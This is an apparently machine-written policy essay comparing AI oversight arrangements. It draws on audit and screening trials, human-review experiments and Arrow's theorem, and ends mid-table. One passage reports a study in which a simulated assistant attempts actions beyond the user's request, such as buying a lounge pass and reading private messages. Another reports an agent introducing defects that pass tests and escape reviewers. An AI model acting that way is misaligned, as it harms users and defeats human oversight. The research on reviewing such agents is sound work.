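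Shavell extended the model to cases where the regulator knows something about the risk that the parties don't. If the danger is greater than the parties believe, the regulator should raise the standard. If it is much smaller, they already take enough care and may not need a standard. In his example, the best standard alongside liability is $81 when the hidden part of the harm is $20,000, $70 when it is $10,000, and zero when there is none. Public testing of AI models can therefore do more than catch violations, since the results can show whether developers are underestimating a danger they share.

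Shavell thought actual law broadly follows this pattern. Courts handle most everyday accidents, while regulators have a larger role in hazards such as explosives and pollution, where a company may be unable to pay or victims may struggle to prove the cause. Like Stein and colleagues, he was comparing a theory with arrangements that already existed. He warned against reading too much into the match because interest groups also influence the law.

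He also observed that a company that meets a safety regulation generally remains liable for the harm it does. Ball's scheme would change this for harm that others cause by misusing a certified developer's model. The best argument for the change is that fear of a mistaken verdict could discourage useful products, an effect that Shavell's model omits. In the model, protecting a developer from lawsuits reduces q to zero for the harms covered, so liability no longer leads the more dangerous developers to take more care than the standard requires. In the top row, the best standard would rise from $70 to $86.12. A private body that offers legal protection should therefore demand more care than a regulator whose companies can still be sued, even though competition for members gives it a reason to demand less.

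## Trials in which two oversight arrangements were compared

Only a comparison of results can confirm which of two oversight arrangements works better, although features such as who pays the auditor can suggest an answer. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign some companies, patients or decisions to one arrangement and the rest to the other, then measure the same outcome in both groups. If the groups are large, random assignment makes them similar on average in every other respect, so a difference in outcomes too large to be explained by chance is an effect of the arrangement.

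A trial can rank two arrangements on an outcome without putting a price on that outcome. If auditors miss 3 violations in 100 under one arrangement and 9 in 100 under another, the first is better on that outcome, however much harm a missed violation does. The trial also measures the size of the gap, but it doesn't show whether 6 fewer misses per 100 violations are worth a higher fee.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

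The Indian state of Gujarat ran a trial of whether companies should choose their own auditors. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its water and air, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. Even so, auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), when an honest audit of a textile plant would cost about 40,000 rupees.

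Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They left 240 under the existing rules and changed four things for the other 233, starting in 2009:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that plants under the old rules reported paying.
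- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, a procedure that the researchers call a backcheck.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for suspended particles in the air, but 59 per cent of the backcheck readings exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

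The improvement doesn't seem to come from better auditors joining the new system. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants it had been assigned to than at its other plants.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one measure of water pollution, it was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment, where the legal limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations on that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit.

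This result is less secure than the one on false reports. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. Water pollution fell clearly, but the change in air pollution and the rise of 2.7 percentage points in the share of readings within the legal limits could both be due to chance. The cuts came mainly from the worst polluters, which risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

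The trial made all four changes together, so it can't show what any one of them would do alone. This matters for the proposal that Illinois assign auditors to AI developers and change nothing else. Duflo and colleagues expect the effect of each change to depend on the others. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the tests still has a reason to skip them, and an auditor who faces backchecks but needs to be rehired still gains from a reputation for leniency. They have some evidence on pay. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the assigned plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But every assigned plant got the bonus at the same time, so something else could have caused the increase.

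The new system is better on honesty and pollution but worse on running cost, so it does not dominate the old one. To judge whether it was worthwhile, Duflo and colleagues had to put a price on pollution. They estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but called these estimates "far from definitive", partly because they had counted only the capital cost of cleaning up. The finding that assigned auditors reported more honestly does not depend on any of these assumptions.

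### The MASAI trial and the question of dominance

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) comes closer to dominance. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software first rated each examination's risk, then one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones. The software also helped the radiologists spot tumours. A regulator short of experts could use the same approach to decide which AI test results need a second reviewer.

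*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome for 105,915 women. The figures below for workload and cancers found come from an earlier analysis, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists | What the trial supports |
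|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | Baseline | AI-supported reading needs less work |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | AI-supported reading finds more |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | AI-supported reading is not much worse and may be better |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% | AI-supported reading finds a larger share |
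| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% | No difference found |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that is diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled round. Gommers and colleagues tested whether AI-supported reading was "non-inferior", meaning that its rate of interval cancers was at most 20 per cent higher than without AI. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This result met the criterion for non-inferiority but did not show that AI-supported reading reduced interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presented the 12 per cent reduction as a finding. Using the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported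 Mammography Screening*, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance can easily produce.

AI-supported reading dominates on the averages in the table, because it is better on four outcomes and equal on the fifth. The evidence for dominance is weaker than the averages suggest, because AI-supported reading could cause up to 18 per cent more interval cancers, in which case it would not be "at least as good" on that criterion. A health service could still reasonably accept a small risk of this in return for 44 per cent less reading, but that would be a trade-off.

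The rise in sensitivity doesn't settle the matter, because sensitivity depends on the number of cancers found as well as the number missed. The software group had about 340 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers, giving the published sensitivity of 80.5 per cent. If interval cancers had been as frequent as in the other group, sensitivity would still have been about 78.5 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers, some of which might never have harmed the patient. A position paper by the European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening regards this as unlikely, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but small tumours are also the most likely to be ones that would never have caused harm.

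The table also leaves out the price of the software and any loss of skill among radiologists who read fewer images. When more costs are counted, an arrangement may no longer dominate. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* models a more automated arrangement, in which software works alone. In the model, the software missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 under double reading, but it produced many more false alarms and raised total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars.

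### Experiments on people who review AI

MASAI used software to help people check images. AI oversight more often requires people to check the software, and adding a person doesn't always help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments, all older than today's AI agents. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to do better than the people alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer who is worse than the system will sometimes overrule it when it is right. Many of the tasks had little to do with safety, but the results are a good reason to test a human check before relying on it.

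In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model screened the actions and passed the doubtful ones to the user. The third group wrote rules beforehand for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

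| Average result | User decides every action | Model screens actions | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for a decision | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

On these averages, model screening is better than user-written rules on all three measures. Having the user decide every action blocks the most but takes the most time, so dominance can't rank it against either alternative. Model screening's lead over the rules is uncertain, because the difference in blocking was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The lead also depends on the screening model, which happened to refer all seven unrequested actions to the user, and a model that let one through would have done worse.

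The rules did badly mostly because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked them about. The trial is limited because nobody's real money or messages were at stake and because Yan assigned the last recruits to the rules group instead of randomizing them. It is still useful evidence against the assumption that people will be better protected if they write their own rules.

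Other studies have varied what reviewers see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed a defect that made a test fail, but they often missed one that passed the available tests, and were often highly confident when they missed it. They ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect. Showing reviewers more of an agent's work does not fully solve this problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people using a detailed display of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. Displays that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also make people trust the result too readily.

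Professional inspectors may do better than these volunteers. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, in nine studies but not in four others. All four used experts on tasks from their own work, and the bias was much weaker in the three of the nine that did the same. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a field trial in court, with a sample of 1,891, in which giving judges a computer-generated risk score had no detectable effect, and judges showed no sign of relying on the score too much. AI auditors are paid experts, so Yan's approval rates probably overstate how often they would approve a bad action. But experts can also ignore a useful warning, which would waste the money spent on the tool.

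### Why outcome measures mislead

The number of violations an overseer finds is the number that exist multiplied by the share it detects. An auditor who reports 10 violations may have caught half of 20 or a tenth of 100. If the count rises to 20 the next year, the developer may have become more careless or the auditor more thorough, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

In Gujarat, assigned auditors reported pollution 0.10 standard deviations higher than chosen auditors did, and they were 15 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit. A minister who saw only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform made the plants dirtier, but the later survey found that they had become cleaner. The backchecks and the survey prevented this mistake by measuring pollution independently of the auditors being evaluated.

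In MASAI, interval cancers similarly give an estimate of what screening missed. They are an imperfect count of mistakes, since a fast-growing tumour may not have existed on the day of the scan. But new tumours should be about equally common in two large random groups, so they shouldn't favour either arrangement. The equivalent for AI would be to count the serious hazards discovered in the two years after a clean audit. This would take time and would miss any hazard that nobody discovers.

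High approval rates are ambiguous in the same way, because a reviewer who approves 95 per cent of an agent's actions may be supervising a well-behaved agent or may have stopped reading. In Yan's study, the two could be distinguished because the researcher had decided in advance which actions went beyond the user's request. People who wrote rules approved 74 per cent of the requests to read private messages, compared with 35 per cent among those who decided every action. Without the researcher's labels, as in an ordinary log, the higher figure could have been mistaken for evidence of a more trustworthy assistant.

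Organisations can create similar labels by planting known errors or by having a second person recheck a sample of decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the machine. This helps detect rubber-stamping, because an audit of disagreements alone would miss reviewers who never disagree.

People have a reason to game any measure that carries a reward or a penalty. Under the old rules in Gujarat, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings for suspended particles fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, but only 19 per cent of the backchecks did. Auditors were apparently inventing readings low enough to comply but not so low that they looked suspicious. Under the new system, 39 per cent of the readings fell in this range, compared with 14 per cent of the backchecks, so some invention probably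 continued.

The accuracy bonus also had a weakness. Its formula averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the backchecks across pollutants, so an auditor could offset understating one pollutant by overstating another. Plants also knew the audit dates and could run their cleaning equipment on those days. Random, unannounced backchecks are harder to game, though Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who do them might eventually collude with the auditors.

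### How far the results carry to frontier developers

The Gujarat trial is good evidence that auditors respond to who selects and pays them, and that incentive isn't specific to factories. But a backcheck requires something that a second person can measure. A second technician can sample the same chimney with the same equipment, whereas two honest AI auditors may disagree about whether a developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk is adequate. Backchecks would work best on the parts of an audit that someone can repeat, such as a standard test of a model or a check that the developer kept a promised record.

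The effect on pollution also depended on penalties. The White House accord has no penalties, so honest reports under it might change nothing. The Illinois fines are small compared with a large developer's revenue. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of a frontier developer would.

The small number of frontier developers is a harder problem for anyone who wants to repeat the experiment. Suppose a government randomly assigned three of the six companies that met White House officials in December to public inspectors and the other three to private auditors. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if all three inspected companies did better than all three audited ones, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Chance would make one group, whichever it was, do better than the other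 in this way one time in 10. Ranking the six companies cannot produce a stronger result.

Rare disasters make the problem much worse. Suppose that private audits leave each developer with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster and that inspectors halve it. A trial with the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance would need about 4,700 developer-years under each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With three developers in each group, that would take more than 1,500 years. MASAI enrolled over 100,000 women, and its results still didn't establish whether interval cancers had fallen.

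None of the experiments above assigned AI developers to different audit regimes. Such a trial may exist, but it can't have compared the results of the Illinois audits with those of embedded evaluators, because the first Illinois audits aren't due until 2028.

A more practical trial would randomise pieces of work instead of companies. A government could plant known flaws in test models and sets of safety records, then assign each model or set at random to private auditors or public inspectors. If each flaw were an independent test, about 100 flaws under each arrangement would usually be enough to distinguish a team that finds 60 per cent from one that finds 40 per cent. The government could also have specialists repeat a random fifth of the tests in real audits.

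Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and the trial would provide little evidence about flaws that nobody has thought to plant. It would also measure auditors' skill better than their independence, because an auditor has no reason to be lenient towards a test model that belongs to no client. To learn whether private auditors go easy on the developers that pay them, the government would have to recheck their paid work.

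## Combining rankings that disagree

A trial might establish which arrangement finds the most planted flaws, but a government also cares about cost and independence, and its rankings on those criteria may disagree. No arrangement dominates another in the illustrative table, so choosing one requires a rule for combining the rankings. Most research on such rules concerns elections. *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria decision aiding* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, 2008) explains that choosing by several criteria has the same structure as an election, with criteria in place of voters and options in place of candidates.

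### A majority of criteria can go in a circle

The simplest rule is to prefer whichever of two arrangements is better on more criteria. Under this rule the company-chosen auditor (A) loses to each of the others, because it is better only on running cost. That leaves the mandated audit (B), the embedded evaluators (C) and the public inspectorate (D).

| Criterion (illustrative rankings) | Best | Middle | Worst |
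|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | B | C | D |
| Depth of access | C | D | B |
| Independence | D | B | C |

B beats C because it is cheaper and more independent. C beats D because it is cheaper and has deeper access. D beats B because it has deeper access and is more independent. These comparisons form a cycle, so whichever of the three a government picks, another is better on two of the three criteria.

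The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). In 1954 Kenneth May used it to explain experiments in which individuals' preferences were circular. Someone who compares options two at a time and picks the one that is better in more respects can prefer B to C, C to D and D to B without misjudging any of them.

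Engineers face the problem too. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, gives an example with four designs, labeled a to d in order of increasing power. From best to worst, they rank a, b, c, d by weight; c, b, d, a by power relative to weight; and d, a, b, c by cost. On two of the three criteria, a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a, so these designs form a cycle. Designs a, c and d form another.

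If all rankings on each criterion were equally likely, three options and three criteria would produce a cycle in only 12 of 216 cases, or about 6 per cent. The chance grows with the number of options and criteria. Under the same assumption, Bouyssou and colleagues put the chance that no candidate beats all the others at about one half for 25 voters and 11 candidates.

Reversing the order of two arrangements on a single criterion can break the cycle in the illustrative table. If the evaluators ranked above the mandated audit on either running cost or independence, they would beat both other arrangements. If the inspectorate ranked above the evaluators on depth of access, it would beat both others. The table's ranking is open to dispute in all three cases.

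Unequal weights break the cycle only if one criterion has at least half of the total weight. Each arrangement wins its comparison on two of the three criteria, and any two together outweigh a third that has less than half. Weights of 40, 35 and 25 per cent therefore leave the cycle in place. A weight of 60 per cent on running cost removes it, but the overall order is then just the order by running cost.

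A legislature may not notice a cycle, because it usually votes on two proposals at a time. If it compares B with C and then the winner with D, D wins. If it starts with C and D, B wins, and if it starts with D and B, C wins. The arrangement introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result. Bouyssou and colleagues point out that parliaments often consider amendments this way.

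### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't limited to majority rule. With three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of the following conditions, restated here for criteria:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible set of rankings.
2. **Ordering.** It always produces a complete ranking from best to worst, with ties allowed but no cycles.
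3. **Unanimity.** If one option is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two options depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, not on how any other option ranks.
5. **Non-dictatorship.** No single criterion determines the overall order of every pair that it distinguishes.

Majority rule fails the ordering condition, as the cycle shows.

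The cycle also helps explain the proof. A complete ranking can't put B above C, C above D and D above B, so the rule must go against two criteria on at least one of these pairs. Suppose it places C level with or above B, although only depth of access favours C. By independence, it must do the same whenever the criteria rank B and C this way, wherever they rank D.

Now suppose D is worse than B on every criterion. Unanimity places B above D, and C is at least level with B, so C ranks above D even if D is both cheaper and more independent than C. Depth of access alone has therefore determined the order of C and D. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that access determines every comparison, which violates non-dictatorship. If the rule had gone against two criteria on a different pair, the same steps would have made running cost or independence the dictator.

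### Do the conditions suit criteria?

Philosophers of science have argued about this since Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to the choice between scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn had claimed that scientists can weigh criteria such as accuracy and simplicity in many reasonable ways, none of them uniquely right. Okasha observed that the theorem seems to imply there is no reasonable way at all. He found its conditions plausible for criteria, and looked for a way around the result by using more information than rankings provide.

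Unanimity is the hardest condition to reject. It requires only that when one arrangement ranks above another on every criterion, the combined ranking also places it higher. Anyone who objects to a particular result can usually trace the objection to a criterion missing from the list.

Michael Morreau argued against requiring an unrestricted domain, because a rule for choosing theories doesn't have to handle rankings that could never occur. A voter could have had different preferences, but if one theory is simpler than another, it could hardly have been otherwise. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted the point but replied that the impossibility can survive on a smaller set of rankings. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, had himself noted that some variants of the theorem require only a sufficiently varied set of rankings. Okasha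 also reports a result by John Weymark for two criteria, one fixed and one free to vary, with no ties. In this case a rule can meet the remaining conditions, but for any three options, a single criterion determines the order of at least one pair.

Morreau's objection has less force for AI oversight, because the rankings could easily have been different. The cost of an inspectorate depends on wages and on how many developers it serves, and the depth of an auditor's access depends on what lawmakers write. A ministry that wants to fix its rule before the evidence arrives also needs one that works whatever the evidence turns out to be. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) defends the condition on similar practical grounds, arguing that people want one rule they can use in many situations.

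Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule produces no cycles if the number of voters, or here criteria, is odd and their rankings fit a common line. The rankings fit if the options can be arranged, for example from the lightest oversight to the strictest, so that each criterion has a best point on the line and its ranking falls away on both sides. Of any three options on such a line, the middle one never comes last. In the illustrative table, each of the three arrangements comes last on some criterion, so no such line exists.

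The ordering condition could also be relaxed. Boyer-Kassem suggests that people may not need a complete ranking when they don't have to pick one option, as when a university teaches two rival theories. A government could run two oversight arrangements side by side for a year, if it has the money.

Economists have also tried a weaker version of the condition, in which option X can tie with Y, and Y with Z, without X tying with Z. Allan Gibbard showed that this leads to rules under which each criterion in some group has a veto. One option ranks above another if it is better on every criterion in the group, and cannot rank above it if it is worse on any of them. When the group includes all the criteria, this is nearly the same as dominance with the unranked pairs relabelled as ties. All four arrangements in the illustrative table would then tie, which would not help a government choose between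 them.

### The Borda count and the list of options

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving each option points for its place on each criterion and ranking the options by their totals. This always gives a complete ranking but breaks the independence condition. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place none. In the illustrative table, B, C and D tie at 3 points each.

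Suppose someone adds a slightly worse copy of B to the list, such as a mandated audit with a slightly higher fee, one fewer document for the auditor to see, and a right for the developer to comment on the draft. The copy ranks just below B on every criterion. First place now earns 3 points because there are four options.

| Options on the list (illustrative rankings) | B | C | D | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
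| B, C and D | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
| With a worse copy of B | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| With a worse copy of C | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| With a worse copy of D | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

B wins in the second row because each option gains a point for every criterion on which it ranks above the added copy of B. B ranks above the copy on all three criteria, D on two (access and independence), and C only on access. The copy comes last, but adding it breaks the tie in B's favor, even though we have learned nothing new about B, C or D. Adding a worse copy of C or D instead makes the original win.

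An analyst could remove dominated options before counting, which would eliminate all three copies. But a variant survives if it is even trivially better than the original in one respect. If the variant of B costs slightly less than B but is slightly worse on access and independence, B and D get 5 points each, while C and the variant get 4 each. Adding a slightly changed version of audit B therefore drops the evaluators, option C, out of a three-way tie with B and D.

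Voting on two proposals at a time can also select a worse copy of a rejected proposal. Suppose a legislature compares C with B, then the winner with D, and then that winner with a worse copy of C. B beats C, D beats B, and the copy beats D because it is cheaper and has deeper access. The legislature adopts the copy, although C is better on every criterion. Bouyssou and colleagues describe an election with this structure, in which the voters elect a candidate they all like less than one they already rejected.

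Bouyssou and colleagues also show that the Borda winner can change when two losing candidates withdraw. They consider this a bigger problem for decisions than for elections, because an analyst's list of options largely comes from the analysis itself. A consultant who includes three versions of the audit and one inspectorate may change the result without intending to.

*Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014), by Davide Rizza, defends the Borda count and disputes Okasha's account of what information is missing. As Gaertner explains, Rizza thinks the rankings contain useful information about which options lie between others, and that comparing pairs separately ignores it. The Borda count treats two options as further apart when more options lie between them. That may be reasonable if the list is a fair sample of the possible options. In the example, however, the copy lies between B and C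 on running cost and adds a point to the gap between them, although neither arrangement's running cost has changed.

Whoever writes the list should therefore agree with the other parties on what counts as a separate arrangement before the ranking starts, and then include only the best version of each. The parties may still disagree, because an audit by a firm that the state assigns could be a version of the mandated audit or an arrangement of its own. An analyst who uses the Borda count anyway should repeat it with each option removed in turn and report whether the winner changes.

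### Strict priority

A government can give up Arrow's non-dictatorship condition instead of his independence condition. It ranks the options by the criterion it considers most important and uses the next criterion only to break ties. This strict priority rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions. In the illustrative table without A, the inspectorate wins if the top criterion is the overseer's independence, the evaluators win if it is access, and the mandated audit wins if it is running cost.

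Under strict priority, no gain on a lower criterion, however large, can make up for any loss on the first. Few people believe this about AI oversight. If independence came first, the government would have to choose a very slightly more independent arrangement even if it cost ten times as much and had far shallower access.

Okasha discusses a similar proposal for science, in which fit with the data comes first and simplicity only breaks ties. He objects that someone would still have to rank the remaining criteria, and that data contain errors, so a theory that fits them slightly better isn't always the better theory. Estimates of independence or access are at least as uncertain as most scientific data, so under strict priority a tiny difference that may only be an error can decide the comparison regardless of the other criteria.

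The cycle can return if the government tries to fix this by ignoring small differences. Suppose three arrangements cost $10 million, $10.9 million and $11.8 million a year, and each has deeper access than the one before. The government puts running cost first but treats differences under $1 million as ties, which it breaks by depth of access. It prefers the second arrangement to the first and the third to the second. But it prefers the first to the third, because the first is $1.8 million cheaper.

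### Minimum standards

A government could instead set a minimum for one or more criteria and reject every arrangement that falls short. Engineers do this routinely. Gaertner cites Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson, who observe that a design must withstand a certain stress and comply with regulations before anyone compares it with others.

In the illustrative table, a single standard can be enough to produce a winner:

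| Standard (illustrative rankings) | Rejected | Remaining pair | Winner by majority of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost no higher than that of C | D | B and C | B |
| Access at least as deep as that of D | B | C and D | C |
| Independence at least equal to that of B | C | B and D | D |

Majority rule works well for a choice between two options, where Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. But the three arrangements form a cycle, so if a standard rules one out, the winner depends on which one was removed. The official who sets the standard therefore has as much power as the one who sets the order of votes. A standard is easier to defend if someone fixes it before seeing the options and justifies it without referring to them, for example by the level of access needed to test whether a model helps with biological weapons.

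Minimum standards also treat a narrow failure like a complete one and give no credit for exceeding the minimum. This makes sense where falling short would make the oversight useless. It makes less sense for running cost, where going $1 over a limit is barely worse than staying $1 under it, unless the budget is fixed. Several arrangements may meet the standards, or none may, and Gaertner doubts that constraints generally prevent cycles in the remaining rankings.

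### Weights from a ranking of criteria

People who can't say how much more important one criterion is than another can often say which is more important. The rank-order centroid method turns such a ranking into weights by averaging all the weights that are consistent with it. For three criteria in descending order of importance, every permitted set of weights is a mixture of three extremes:

- all the weight on the first criterion (1, 0, 0)
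- equal weight on the first two (1/2, 1/2, 0)
- equal weight on all three (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

The average of these extremes is 0.611 for the most important criterion, 0.278 for the next and 0.111 for the last. With n criteria, the weight of the criterion in place k is

(1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n)

The method assumes that every permitted set of weights is equally likely to be right, but people who have only ranked the criteria haven't said that. Suppose officials rank depth of access first, independence second and running cost third, and give arrangements 2, 1 or 0 points on each criterion, as in the illustrative table. The centroid weights give the evaluators 1.33 and the inspectorate 1.17. But with these points, the inspectorate scores higher whenever independence has more than a third of the weight. For example, weights of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 follow the same order of importance but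 give the inspectorate 1.25 and the evaluators 1.05.

Even if the weights are exactly right, the method needs scores with meaningful differences. Suppose the best arrangement on each criterion scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the middle one scores 50 on independence and running cost. The inspectorate is in the middle on access, and the result depends on its score there. If that score is 50, the evaluators win by 66.7 to 58.3. If it is 90, because inspectors can see nearly everything that embedded evaluators can, the inspectorate wins by 82.8 to 66.7. The lead changes at about 64. All of these access scores are consistent with the same illustrative rankings.

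The importance of a criterion also depends on how much the options differ on it. Running cost may deserve little weight when the arrangements cost between $5 million and $6 million a year, but a great deal when they cost between $5 million and $500 million. Officials should therefore rank the criteria by how much it matters to move from the worst option to the best on each, because there is no clear answer to whether cost matters more than independence in general.

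### Outranking and vetoes

Arrow and Raynaud (1986), in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making*, studied the problem in industry, where managers may have to rank many options on many criteria that conflict or have no common unit. They examined outranking, which compares options in pairs to see whether enough criteria favour one of them. They also looked for rankings they called prudent orders, which keep the largest overruled majority as small as possible. This helps when one preference in a cycle rests on a bare majority and the others on large ones, because the ranking can then overrule the bare majority.

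Prudence doesn't help choose an order in the illustrative cycle. Each comparison there is two criteria against one, and every order of B, C and D overrules at least one such majority, so all six orders are equally prudent. Arrow and Raynaud conjectured that four particular outranking methods together produce all the prudent orders under a certain condition, but Lansdowne showed in *Outranking methods for multicriterion decision making* that the conjecture is false.

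Another family of outranking methods, which the French researcher Bernard Roy pioneered in the 1960s, adds a veto. One option outranks another if criteria with enough combined weight favour it and it isn't drastically worse on any other criterion. Suppose a government decides that an arrangement can never outrank one with far deeper access, and that the evaluators have far deeper access than the mandated audit. The audit then no longer outranks the evaluators, but the evaluators still outrank the inspectorate, and the inspectorate still outranks the audit. Nothing outranks the evaluators, so they are the natural choice.

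A veto on running cost could change the result. If the inspectorate costs so much more than the audit that the veto stops it from outranking the audit, then nothing outranks the audit. An analyst therefore needs to know whether each gap is larger than some limit. A bound on the gap may be enough, without an exact measurement, but the rankings don't contain this information. Someone must also justify the limits, and two officials with different limits can reach opposite conclusions from the same rankings.

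A veto can also leave a pair without any order. After a veto in the first example, neither the audit nor the evaluators outrank the other. Roy's approach accepts such gaps, which is sensible when there isn't enough information to order the pair. As a result, the method may not identify a single best option.

### Making the criteria comparable

The economist Amartya Sen traced Arrow's impossibility to a shortage of information. He found that measuring the size of differences on each criterion separately isn't enough to avoid the impossibility. An analyst might know that the gap in access between C and D is half the gap between D and B, and have equally good measurements of independence, but still not know whether a given gain in access is larger than a given loss of independence. Sen also proved that the impossibility disappears once some comparisons between individuals, or here between criteria,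 are possible.

Okasha points out that combining criteria doesn't always require a common unit. An analyst can compare percentage changes in two criteria if each has a true zero, as hazards caught and money spent do. Suppose an audit catches 10 hazards for $2 million and an inspectorate catches 30 for $12 million. The audit ranks higher because it catches 5 hazards per million dollars and the inspectorate catches 2.5, and converting the costs to euros doesn't change that order. Ranking by this ratio avoids the impossibility result.

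But other rules do so too. A government that considers missed hazards especially serious could square the number of hazards before dividing by the cost. The audit would then score 50 and the inspectorate 75, which reverses the order. Okasha concludes that the same is true in science, where richer information avoids Arrow's problem of having no acceptable rule but leads back to Kuhn's problem of having many, with no agreed way to choose between them.

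In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga (2015) argues that the necessary information is seldom available. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but biologists debating in the 1940s whether genes consist of protein or DNA had nothing to count. Okasha replied that he and Stegenga hardly disagreed, since he had claimed only that comparisons are possible in some cases. In AI oversight, running cost has a unit and access might be measured in hours or documents, but independence has no scale on which a 10 per cent loss means anything.

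Boyer-Kassem proposes using grades to make criteria comparable. Officials would grade each option on every criterion, using the same scale from "excellent" to "poor". Majority Judgment, a method that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed, then ranks the options by their median grade. The grades below are invented but keep the order of the illustrative rankings.

| Arrangement (invented grades) | Running cost | Depth of access | Independence | Median |
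|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| C | Fair | Excellent | Poor | Fair |
| D | Poor | Good | Excellent | Good |

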